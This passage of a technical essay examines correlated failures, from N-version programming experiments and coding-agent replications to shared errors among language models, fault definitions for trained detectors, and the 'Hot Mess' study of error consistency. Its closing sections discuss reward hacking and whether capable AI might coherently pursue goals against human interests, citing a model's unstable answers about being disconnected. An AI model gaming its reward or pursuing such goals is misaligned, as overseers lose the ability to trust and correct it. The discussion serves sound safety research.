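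Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed 9,656 times. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reworks the figures. Knight and Leveson put the difference at 100 standard deviations.

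Versions from different universities also failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If version 20 had failed on those inputs at its overall failure rate, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision used. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these mistakes, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

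### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for several years. They objected that students had written the programs casually for a class, that 200 test cases were far too few for critical software, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In their own experiment at UCLA, which used a stricter development process, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance. They argued that a proper process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson found.

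In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had also used students, although paid ones. The 200 test cases were only an entry requirement, applied after the students had done their own testing, and the programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, against 27 per cent in an earlier UCLA experiment. The UCLA specification was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less freedom to write diverse programs.

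Knight and Leveson's most important point was that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Programs can fail together because of different faults. The UCLA group also used only 1,000 inputs. With that many inputs, Knight and Leveson's own 27 programs would have shown about one coincident failure. A NASA-led group that included Kelly later tested 20 programs from four universities on some 900,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

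The reply settles the narrow question, but not how strongly versions of other programs would fail together. Bishop gives a reason to think the launch interceptor program is close to a worst case. Many of its conditions are true if any group of radar points satisfies them. A version that misjudges one group still gives the right answer if another group satisfies the condition, so most mistakes stay hidden. They show only on inputs where no other group satisfies it, and those inputs are the same for every version. Unrelated mistakes in two versions can therefore cause both to fail on the same input. Bishop estimates that this could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred.

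Bishop also reports that the stricter process seems to have helped. In a later flight-control experiment that used it, no faults from the specification remained after acceptance testing, and no fault appeared in more than two of the 12 versions.

Knight and Leveson's data show that voting had a considerable benefit, and they never concluded that it was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, report that a single version failed about 700 times on average in the million inputs, whereas a vote among three failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure counts imply that the vote would have failed about once. In the NASA data, the benefit ranged from twofold to 64-fold depending on which sensor failures the programs had to cope with. Voting helped in every case, but an engineer could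 not have predicted by how much.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

The cost of writing a program several times used to be a major objection to N-version programming. AI coding agents, which combine a language model with a harness (software that lets the model edit files and run code), have largely removed this objection. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original launch interceptor specification to agents built from five harnesses and 23 language models from several companies. Each agent wrote one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations.

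As in the original experiment, a program had to pass 200 test cases, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 passing programs on a million random inputs.

| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
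| Mean failures of one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures of a vote among three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs were better than the students' on average, but voting improved them only threefold. Ron and colleagues call their result strong evidence that voting among agents' programs is useful, and it does help, but three programs voting together still failed about 400 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

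The paper's counts suggest why. They fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared ten further failures. On those 419 inputs θ is 18/48, or 0.375, and a vote among three programs chosen at random fails 31 per cent of the time, which gives the 131 failures in the table. The programs failed 387 times on average, with 157 of those failures on these inputs. The other 230 came from mistakes that hardly any other program shared, and most of these failures were due to a single program that failed more than 10,000 times. Voting eliminated nearly all of the 230 but only reduced the 157 to 131.

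The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them can be enormous even though a small one would cover all three.

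Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to come from a hard part, since the requirement itself is clear. The specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles close to 180 degrees, and programs by one of the Gemini models used a different method from the reference program. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which reading of the specification is correct.

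Changing the language or the agent did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. By Bishop's count, no single fault appeared in more than four of the students' 27 versions. Although the agents came from competing companies, they seem to have had more in common than the 27 students at two universities did, possibly because their models learned from much of the same text. That text may well include this specification, which has been public since the 1980s. The evidence still comes from a single specification, which each configuration implemented only once per language.

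### Errors shared between language models

If models from different companies make the same programming mistake, they may also make the same mistakes on other tasks. Anyone who asks several models the same question and trusts the answer they agree on may therefore accept a wrong answer.

The largest comparison is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the models agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. On the 349-model leaderboard, they agreed 42 per cent of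 the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers.

Their method avoids the problem that two models, like two programmers, will both fail on hard questions more often than independence predicts. Difficulty alone does not make them choose the *same* wrong answer, but a tempting wrong option would. An error in the answer key would also make their failures match, because two models that both chose the right answer would both be marked wrong.

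A few wrong answer keys could greatly inflate the measured agreement between good models, which make few real errors. Suppose a test has 30 questions with a wrong key, and two models answer all of these correctly. Both also fail on 270 other questions, where each picks at random among three wrong options. They will agree on about 30 + 90 of the 300 questions marked wrong, or 40 per cent. If two better models both fail on only 70 others, they will agree on about 53 of 100. Measured agreement rises with accuracy even though the models' choices of wrong option are still unrelated.

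Wrong answer keys are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they affect every pair of models, related or not. Kim and colleagues found that on the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on about 7 percentage points more of their errors than other pairs of similar accuracy, and two with the same architecture on about 8 points more, as one would expect if related models inherit some of the same flaws. These increases are modest, since unrelated models already agreed on about 40 per cent of their errors. It is unclear how much of that 40 per cent comes from common training data, tempting options or wrong answer keys.

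Forecasts need no answer key because they can be scored against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Spiro correlated the errors of each pair of models, and the average correlation was 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made no real difference. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively "a single oracle with noise".

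The figure does not support so strong a conclusion, because the models' errors are measured against the same outcomes, which makes them correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters pick unrelated probabilities scattered around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than Spiro's figure. Better evidence of a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

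*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The majority's answer was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

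Majority voting would help someone who did not know which of the 15 models was best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it "does not help". The models averaged about 75 per cent accuracy, and the vote beat 11 of them. It lost to Gemini partly because it counted the weakest model, at 58 per cent, equally with the strongest. If 15 models with 75 per cent accuracy had failed independently, a majority of them would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. The gap between that figure and the vote's actual 84 per cent is a better measure of the effect of shared errors than the loss to Gemini.

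Flaws in the test caused some of the shared errors. Among the ten hardest questions, two asked about a document that the models had not been given, one depended on a court ruling from after their training, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Others had ambiguous wording or involved contested legal doctrine. But such questions cannot account for most of the gap. The majority was wrong on about 48 questions, and all 15 models failed on only five.

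Someone who relies on a vote is equally exposed whether the models fail together because they share a flaw or because the question is hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee's result requires only shared difficulty. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Correcting a wrong answer key changes only the measurement, while supplying a missing document could help every model at once. If the models learned the same mistake from the same data, adding another model trained on that data will do little.

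Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one language model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each of several companies as a grader and compared its marks with the answer key. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It also underestimated stronger models, because it sometimes marked their correct answers as wrong. Some graders gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company, which are the models a developer is most likely to be testing.

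## What counts as a fault in a learned system

The standard definitions of failure are easy to apply to a trained model, but it is hard to say what a fault in one is. This is because no one can list a model's faults the way Knight and Leveson could describe each of the 45 faults in their students' programs. When several language models choose the same wrong answer, they may well share a flaw, but no one can locate it in any of them.

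### Systematic by definition

A trained model's parameters do not wear out, and every copy shares them. Developers therefore have to change the training data, the objective, the training procedure or the system around the model to remove a wrong answer. These are all design changes, so the failures are systematic under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues accept this classification in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), because a component built from data is as deterministic as other software.

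Picking words at random doesn't make a language model's failures a form of wear, since no hardware degrades in the process. Hardware can still cause failures through faults in the machines that run the model. If a particle flips a bit in the memory that holds a parameter, the model on that machine may misbehave while every other copy works normally. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) examines such faults in networks that detect objects on the road. It counts an error as persistent if the network misses an object, or detects one that isn't there, in at least 10 of the 15 frames in a half-second window. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, leaves hardware faults to existing standards and covers only shortcomings of the model itself.

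Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) dispute this classification in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other organisations. They argue that learned models are "stochastic by nature" and have both random and systematic errors. Software standards consider only systematic errors, so in their view those standards do not apply. They count variance as part of the randomness, meaning that a slightly different sample of training data would have produced a different model.

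The sampling of training data is a real source of chance, but it acts only once, during training. Suppose a detector is bad at recognising people on crutches, and a different sample of photographs would have produced one without that weakness. The developers install the same detector in every car, so every car has the weakness. The flaw is therefore systematic, even though it arose by chance, as a programmer's slip might.

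### Three ways failures could be spread

Developers can remove a systematic failure only by changing the design. How many changes they will need, and whether last month's failure rate is a good guide to next month's, depends on how the failures are spread over the inputs. If a detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, for example, at least three quite different patterns of failure could produce that rate.

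| | Random faults | Many separate design faults | A few shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the misses | Every look has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing | Thousands of unrelated weaknesses, each affecting a few rare scenes | One condition, such as dim light, accounts for most misses |
| A second look at the same scene | Almost always succeeds | Fails again | Fails again, and may well fail for the next pedestrian too |
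| One successful correction | Has nothing specific to correct | Removes a tiny share of the misses | May remove most of them |
| Miss rate in a new city | Stays the same | Changes somewhat | May change many times over |

The random model could describe the failures that users see in a deterministic detector, even though nothing inside the detector happens at random. This is because inputs arrive unpredictably, as Littlewood and Strigini argued for ordinary software. Whether the model fits those failures depends on whether one miss makes another more likely.

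The other two patterns are both systematic but require different work. Developers correcting many separate faults face the diminishing returns that Adams found at IBM, but when failures share a few causes, it helps to look for the cause before correcting anything.

### What a trained model lacks

In written software, engineers can often trace a failure to a particular place. The Mars Polar Lander's program, for example, needed one extra line to clear a stored value. But a neural network's output depends on a great many parameters, and the same parameters also contribute to correct outputs, so no single parameter is the mistake.

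Burton therefore adapts the chain of fault, error and failure that Avižienis and colleagues described. Limits in the training data or the architecture cause an "insufficiency" in the model. Certain inputs, called "triggering conditions", expose this insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. A safety-related failure follows if later processing does not catch that output. Both quoted terms come from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that covers hazards arising without any malfunction.

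The insufficiency takes the place of the fault, but engineers can rarely find it by inspection. Someone reading the reactor program's code could have noticed, before any sensor returned a negative number, that the program would stall on one. For a trained model, engineers mostly infer the insufficiency from the failures it causes.

A trained model also lacks a complete specification. Burton writes that, except in trivial applications, nobody can specify the correct output for every input, so training data stand in for a detailed specification. A requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate.

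Engineers usually fill the gap with a rate, for example that the detector must find 99 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. Because this specification allows one miss in 100, a single missed pedestrian does not count as a failure, even though the car that relies on the detector may hit that pedestrian. The detector violates the specification only if it misses more than one in 100.

Faults in a learned system can't be clearly separated from one another. In a conventional program, two failures come from the same fault if one correction to the code removes both. But suppose a trained detector misses people in dark coats at dusk and cyclists at night. Training it on more night pictures might fix half of each kind of failure, while training it on more pictures of dark coats might fix only the first kind. The number of faults then depends on which remedy the developers try, so reliability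 growth models that start from a fixed number of faults have no well-defined value for that number.

### A detector that misses people in the dark

In *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems*, Shaowang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran YOLOv3, a neural network that finds objects in pictures, on three scenes from surveillance cameras and compared its count of people with the true number. It undercounted in particular places, such as behind a street light. In one sequence, its counts became less accurate as a group of people walked into a dark area. Shaowang and colleagues conclude that such errors are "not as unpredictable as one would think".

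This supports the idea of a few shared causes, but another of their results counts against it. They trained decision trees to predict from brightness, colour and the number of edges whether a count would be right, too low or too high. On new frames, the trees scored between 32 and 34 per cent, no better than guessing among three outcomes. People can see a pattern on a map of the errors, but darkness alone does not predict when the next error will occur.

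Suppose a car's detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 30 per cent at night, and only 2 per cent of the pedestrians in its training pictures appear at night. Where is the fault?

The training data are the most obvious place to look for the fault, and adding night pictures would probably help. But the existing pictures might be adequate for a car that drives only by day, so whether they are deficient depends on the use. The labels may also be wrong. If the people who labelled the pictures could not see a man in the shadows, their labels trained the detector to ignore him. If the test labels have the same error, the test will count the miss as a correct answer.

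The training objective may also be at fault. If it treats all misses alike, training will reduce the average miss rate, which is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%. Cutting daytime misses from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent would lower this average by 0.69 percentage points, while eliminating every miss at night would lower it by only 0.60. The daytime improvement therefore scores better, even though it leaves the night-time miss rate at 30 per cent. Delseny and colleagues suggest choosing an objective that penalises harmful errors more heavily.

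The fault could also be in the architecture. A detector that judges each frame separately cannot use the fact that someone was visible under a lamp a second earlier. If the camera records too little light, training will not help, and the car needs another sensor. Shaowang and colleagues note that a lighting problem with a fixed camera may have no software solution and that someone may have to move the camera.

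Someone also decided to let the car drive at night. If 40 per cent of the pedestrians it meets are out after dark, it misses 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6% of them, eight times the average on the training mix. Keeping the car off the road at night would lower the rate to 1 per cent without changing any parameters.

The decision to deploy also covers how the rest of the car handles an uncertain detection. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) cites the experimental car that killed a pedestrian in poor light in March 2018. Investigators found that the car's decision-making could not cope with realistic perception errors. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that neither perception nor decision-making is adequate or inadequate by itself, because what matters is how the two work together.

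Changing any of the four could therefore remove many or all of the failures. Conventional software can also offer several possible fixes. Ariane 5's engineers could have protected the number conversion, stopped the alignment routine at lift-off or kept the processors running after an error. But each of those was a specific edit whose effect an engineer could have worked out from the code, whereas developers who retrain a detector have to test it again to find out what they changed.

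### Khlaaf's objection to hardware techniques

Khlaaf (2023) argues against treating the model as a part with a failure rate, which is tempting when nobody can locate or count the faults. Her main example in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, is failure modes and effects analysis, which works through a system part by part.

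Khlaaf writes that the method suits hardware because engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it breaks. Software fails systematically, and its failures are closely tied to the behaviour its designers intended. Measuring its safety through random failures is therefore "technically infeasible" and does not help find the design problems that cause them. An analysis focused on parts also misses failures that emerge from the whole system. Khlaaf thinks AI models have the same problems to a greater degree because they are larger, more complex and less predictable. She recommends methods that assess a whole system, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

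*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) is an example of the approach she opposes. The title refers to mean time between failures, a standard hardware measure, and the method applies it to errors of perception in self-driving cars. For motorway driving, it multiplies the share of time spent in each of three speed ranges by the chance of a potentially dangerous situation in that range, then adds the results:

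0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.20.

About one in five severe perception errors can therefore cause the vehicle to fail. Engineers can work backwards from a target failure rate for the vehicle to find the error rate allowed for its detector.

The calculation assumes that misses are equally likely at every speed. More generally, multiplying is valid only if errors and dangerous situations do not share a cause, and they often do. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that poor visibility from rain or snow is more likely when the road is slippery. In those conditions, the detector misses more cars and the vehicle needs longer to stop.

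Khlaaf's word "infeasible" is too strong. A few thousand representative tests can support a claim of one failure in 1,000, whether the component is learned or programmed. She also uses probabilities herself. In a sample risk assessment, she puts the likelihood that a language model's biased text harms some groups more than others at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, which somebody would have to estimate. Hardware techniques can also find design flaws, as when a fault tree exposed one in the Mars Polar Lander's radio software.

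Her point about causes is stronger. An average miss rate of 1.58 per cent does not show that the imaginary detector is nearly blind at night. An engineer who treated that figure as the failure rate of a part might add a second copy of the detector, which would miss the same people.

### Estimating the probability anyway

Kläs and colleagues still think it makes sense to estimate how often inputs will trigger systematic faults in learned components, which very likely contain some. Standards set a target probability of failure for a whole safety function, such as stopping at a junction, and any remaining systematic faults make that function fail more often, whether or not the calculation includes them.

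One example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. It may overlook a sign, without warning that it is unsure, at most 2 times in 1,000. Engineers test it on 100,000 pictures of stop signs. A component that only just met the target would miss about 200 of them, with a standard deviation of 14. To be 99.99 per cent confident that the component meets the target, the engineers accept it only if it misses fewer than 149.

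Uses outside the intended scope and wrong labels both reduce the number of misses a component is permitted. If one use in 2,000 falls outside the scope, perhaps because the driver has crossed into France, nobody has tested the component under those conditions. Kläs and colleagues therefore count every such use as a failure, which reduces the permitted miss rate from 2 to 1.5 in 1,000. Wrong labels can matter even more. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and could hide a miss, the limit in the original test falls from 149 misses to 64. A monitor that catches some misses while the car is driving makes the limits less strict.

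All this holds only if the pictures are a representative and independent sample. A 56-minute video at 30 frames a second contains about 100,000 pictures, but they could show the same few signs over and over. Kläs and colleagues list correlation within the data as a threat to their method, but they work through only one data problem, wrong labels. Burton adds that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for something as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one.

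In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose adding a margin from learning theory to a model's measured error, rather than relying on the measured error alone. The sum is an upper bound on the model's errors on new data, which they would then use to calculate the probability of a hazard. They concede that for deep networks such bounds are still orders of magnitude away from measured errors.

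Engineers can still look for causes. The safety argument that Kläs and colleagues propose has a second branch, in which developers show that they have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. Salay and colleagues make the probability more informative by measuring a separate miss rate for each condition, such as daylight or darkness, and weighting it by how often the condition occurs. For the imaginary detector, engineers would record 1 per cent by day and 30 per cent at night. They could then see that the detector is weak at night, and predict the 12.6 per cent miss rate for a car that meets 40 per cent of its pedestrians after dark. This method works only for conditions that somebody has thought to measure separately.

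### Treating a deterministic detector as random

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, goes furthest in using the mathematics of random failure. Pai studies an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network checks each image for no-entry signs. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew. It can also brake, but Pai considers only the warning.

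The system collects the network's results for 12 images and confirms a sign if at least 6 are hits. It therefore fails to confirm a real sign if the network misses it in 7 or more images. The safety assessment allows this to happen at most 2 times in 10,000.

Pai describes the network as deterministic and systematic. It also has no memory, so its answer depends only on the current image. Pai nevertheless models each image as an independent trial in which the network misses the sign with probability p. The probability that the system fails is then

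P = the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k),

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. P reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement for the network at 0.1. At that value P is about 5 in 100,000. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten thus becomes part of a system that fails once in 20,000 approaches.

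This entire 2,000-fold improvement comes from assuming independence. The 12 images serve as the redundant components, but they are nearly identical and a single network processes them all.

Pai's figures show how little conditions change across the 12 images. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. In that time the sign comes to look about 30 per cent larger, but any dirt on it, the angle of the sun and the raindrops on the lens hardly change.

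If the network always gave the same answer for all 12 images, the system would fail as often as the network does, 1 time in 10, or 500 times the limit. A much weaker dependence also invalidates the calculation. Suppose one sign in 100 is so dirty that the network misses it in 95 per cent of images, and misses the other signs in 9.1 per cent. The network's average miss rate is still 0.1, so it meets Pai's requirement. But the system fails at almost every dirty sign, so it fails in about one approach in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

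Conversely, a network that missed exactly every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5, far worse than Pai allows. Yet it would score 6 hits in every 12 images, so the system would never fail to warn the crew.

### How alike are successive frames?

Real detectors tend to miss the same object several times in a row. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated". In one recording, a detector lost a black car for three steps and then found it again. It probably lost the car because the car was far away and its dark surface absorbed the sensor's laser light.

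Persistent misses by a detector can mislead a tracker, the software that combines detections over time. Suppose the tracker assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to a car being present, and the detector normally misses 5 per cent of the time. If the tracker treats three misses in a row as independent, that probability drops to 11 per cent. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability drops only to 87.5 per cent, which is more accurate because the car was there all along.

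On complete recordings, allowing for persistent misses raised a standard tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Allowing for persistent detections of objects that don't exist raised the scores much more, from 81.4 to 86.6 and from 60.6 to 74.7. Both kinds of error persist, but how much this matters depends on the detector and the task.

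The same detector can make almost random errors or entirely predictable ones, depending on the cause. Salay and colleagues consider a detector that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. They think engineers can treat the errors in successive frames as independent if rain or snow is interfering with the sensor, but if the car's reflective surface causes the error, it will recur in every frame.

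Long runs of missed detections cause crashes. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a collision. If the detector missed 10 per cent of frames independently, the chance of 14 misses in a row from a given frame would be 1 in 100 trillion. If it still missed 10 per cent overall, but each miss had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 1 in 40.

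Some engineers have built this dependence into their probabilistic models. Piazzoni and colleagues, like *PEM* (2023), use a Markov chain in which the chance of missing an object depends on whether the detector missed it in the previous frame. This lets Piazzoni and colleagues vary how long misses last without changing how common they are.

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but says that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements and that engineers must check the finished system on real, correlated sequences. This is a good answer as far as checking goes, because such a test would expose the network that cannot read dirty signs. But Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between the best and the worst systematic behaviour, and concludes that the requirements describe the worst tolerable case. This does not follow for the limit on misses per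 image, since the network in the dirty-sign example meets that limit and still makes the system fail far too often. The figure of 0.1 is best read as a provisional design goal.

Checking whole sequences also takes much more data. Pai calculates that engineers need about 26,400 independent images to estimate the network's miss rate closely enough. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the system fails on fewer than 2 approaches in 10,000, they would need about 23,000 approaches without a failure, or some 276,000 images. At Pai's average of two signs per flight, they would have to record about 11,500 flights. The approaches would also have to be independent, so repeatedly taxiing past the same clean sign would not be enough.

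## How much of a language model's error is consistent

A language model usually draws its words at random, so researchers can ask it the same question many times and see whether it repeats a mistake or makes a different one each time. Repeating an image adds no information when testing a detector, because the detector gives the same answer every time.

### Bias and variance over repeated samples

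Statisticians split the error of a prediction into bias, which is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance, which is how much the predictions differ from that average. They usually imagine these predictions coming from a model trained many times on different samples of data. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead keep one trained model fixed and sample its answers repeatedly.

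For a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. Let y be the list for the right answer, f the list for one sampled answer, and f̄ the average of the lists over all samples. Then

average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f − f̄|²,

or error = bias² + variance. Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version based on logarithms, but report similar results for both. They define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, after adding up each over all the questions. It is 0 if the model's answer to each question never varies, and approaches 1 as variance comes to account for all the error.

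Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and several models each answer it 30 times.

| Answers in 30 samples | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D 10 times each | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A 15 times; B, C and D 5 times each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A 29 times, B once | 0.067 | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.97 |

The model that scatters its answers over B, C and D scores only 0.33, because it is consistent in never choosing A. The model that chose B once scores 0.97, although B is its only mistake. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability p and is otherwise right, its error is 2p and its bias² is 2p², so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A rare mistake therefore always counts as incoherent, whatever caused it.

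### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues did their research in 2025 in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on general knowledge. In SWE-bench, agents had to fix 500 real software problems, and unit tests checked their fixes. Models also answered questions about how they would behave in situations that matter for safety, such as being disconnected.

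The researchers took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of example questions before the real one and sampled three answers with each set. The measured variance therefore includes changes in the answer caused by the examples.

A model's errors were more incoherent on questions it reasoned about for longer, and on SWE-bench tasks where agents took more actions. Some of the safety questions were open-ended and had no right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers converted each response to them into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only the scatter. The scatter also mostly grew with the length of the reasoning. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample when asked a question about being disconnected.

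Models reason longer about harder questions, so the link between length and incoherence might only reflect difficulty. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones. The result was the same on SWE-bench, where they compared attempts with more and fewer actions.

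Errors can become less consistent without becoming more common. Suppose a program has to pass ten unit tests and fails two on average. The error-incoherence is 0 if the same two tests fail on every attempt, and 0.8 if each of the ten fails on 20 per cent of attempts. The average score is the same in both cases, but in the second some attempts may pass every test.

The effect of model size varied with question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Some of the consistency on easy questions may come from wrong answer keys, which the calculation assumes don't exist. With a wrong key, a good model is marked wrong every time.

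Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining error became more incoherent. But these networks were deterministic, because they always chose the most likely next symbol. The variance came from starting them at 4,096 different points, which shows that a deterministic program can score as highly incoherent.

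Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected in theory, and bias did not change. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging ten answers removes 45 per cent of the total error, and further averaging can never remove more than 50 per cent. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent can't undo its first attempt and try again.

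### Industrial accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", so the reactor melts down. They conclude that research on badly chosen training goals has become relatively more important. This research covers reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

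Real industrial accidents are a poor model for this kind of inconsistency. The computer in Kletz's chemical plant would have frozen its controls during any alarm, and every Patriot battery with the same software lost accuracy at the same rate. Nobody could predict when the dangerous conditions would arise, but the machines responded to them the same way every time.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper switches from its technical definition of "incoherence" to the everyday meaning. A highly capable model that makes almost no errors might have a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would make it extremely incoherent by the paper's definition. RobertM sees no reason to conclude that this would prevent it from coherently pursuing goals against our interests. A broken model that always gives the same answer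 would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the results on model size, if anything, weigh against the claim that larger models are more incoherent.

In the comments below the post, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word had caused "a lot of confusion" and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The author distinguished this from two other possible meanings of coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

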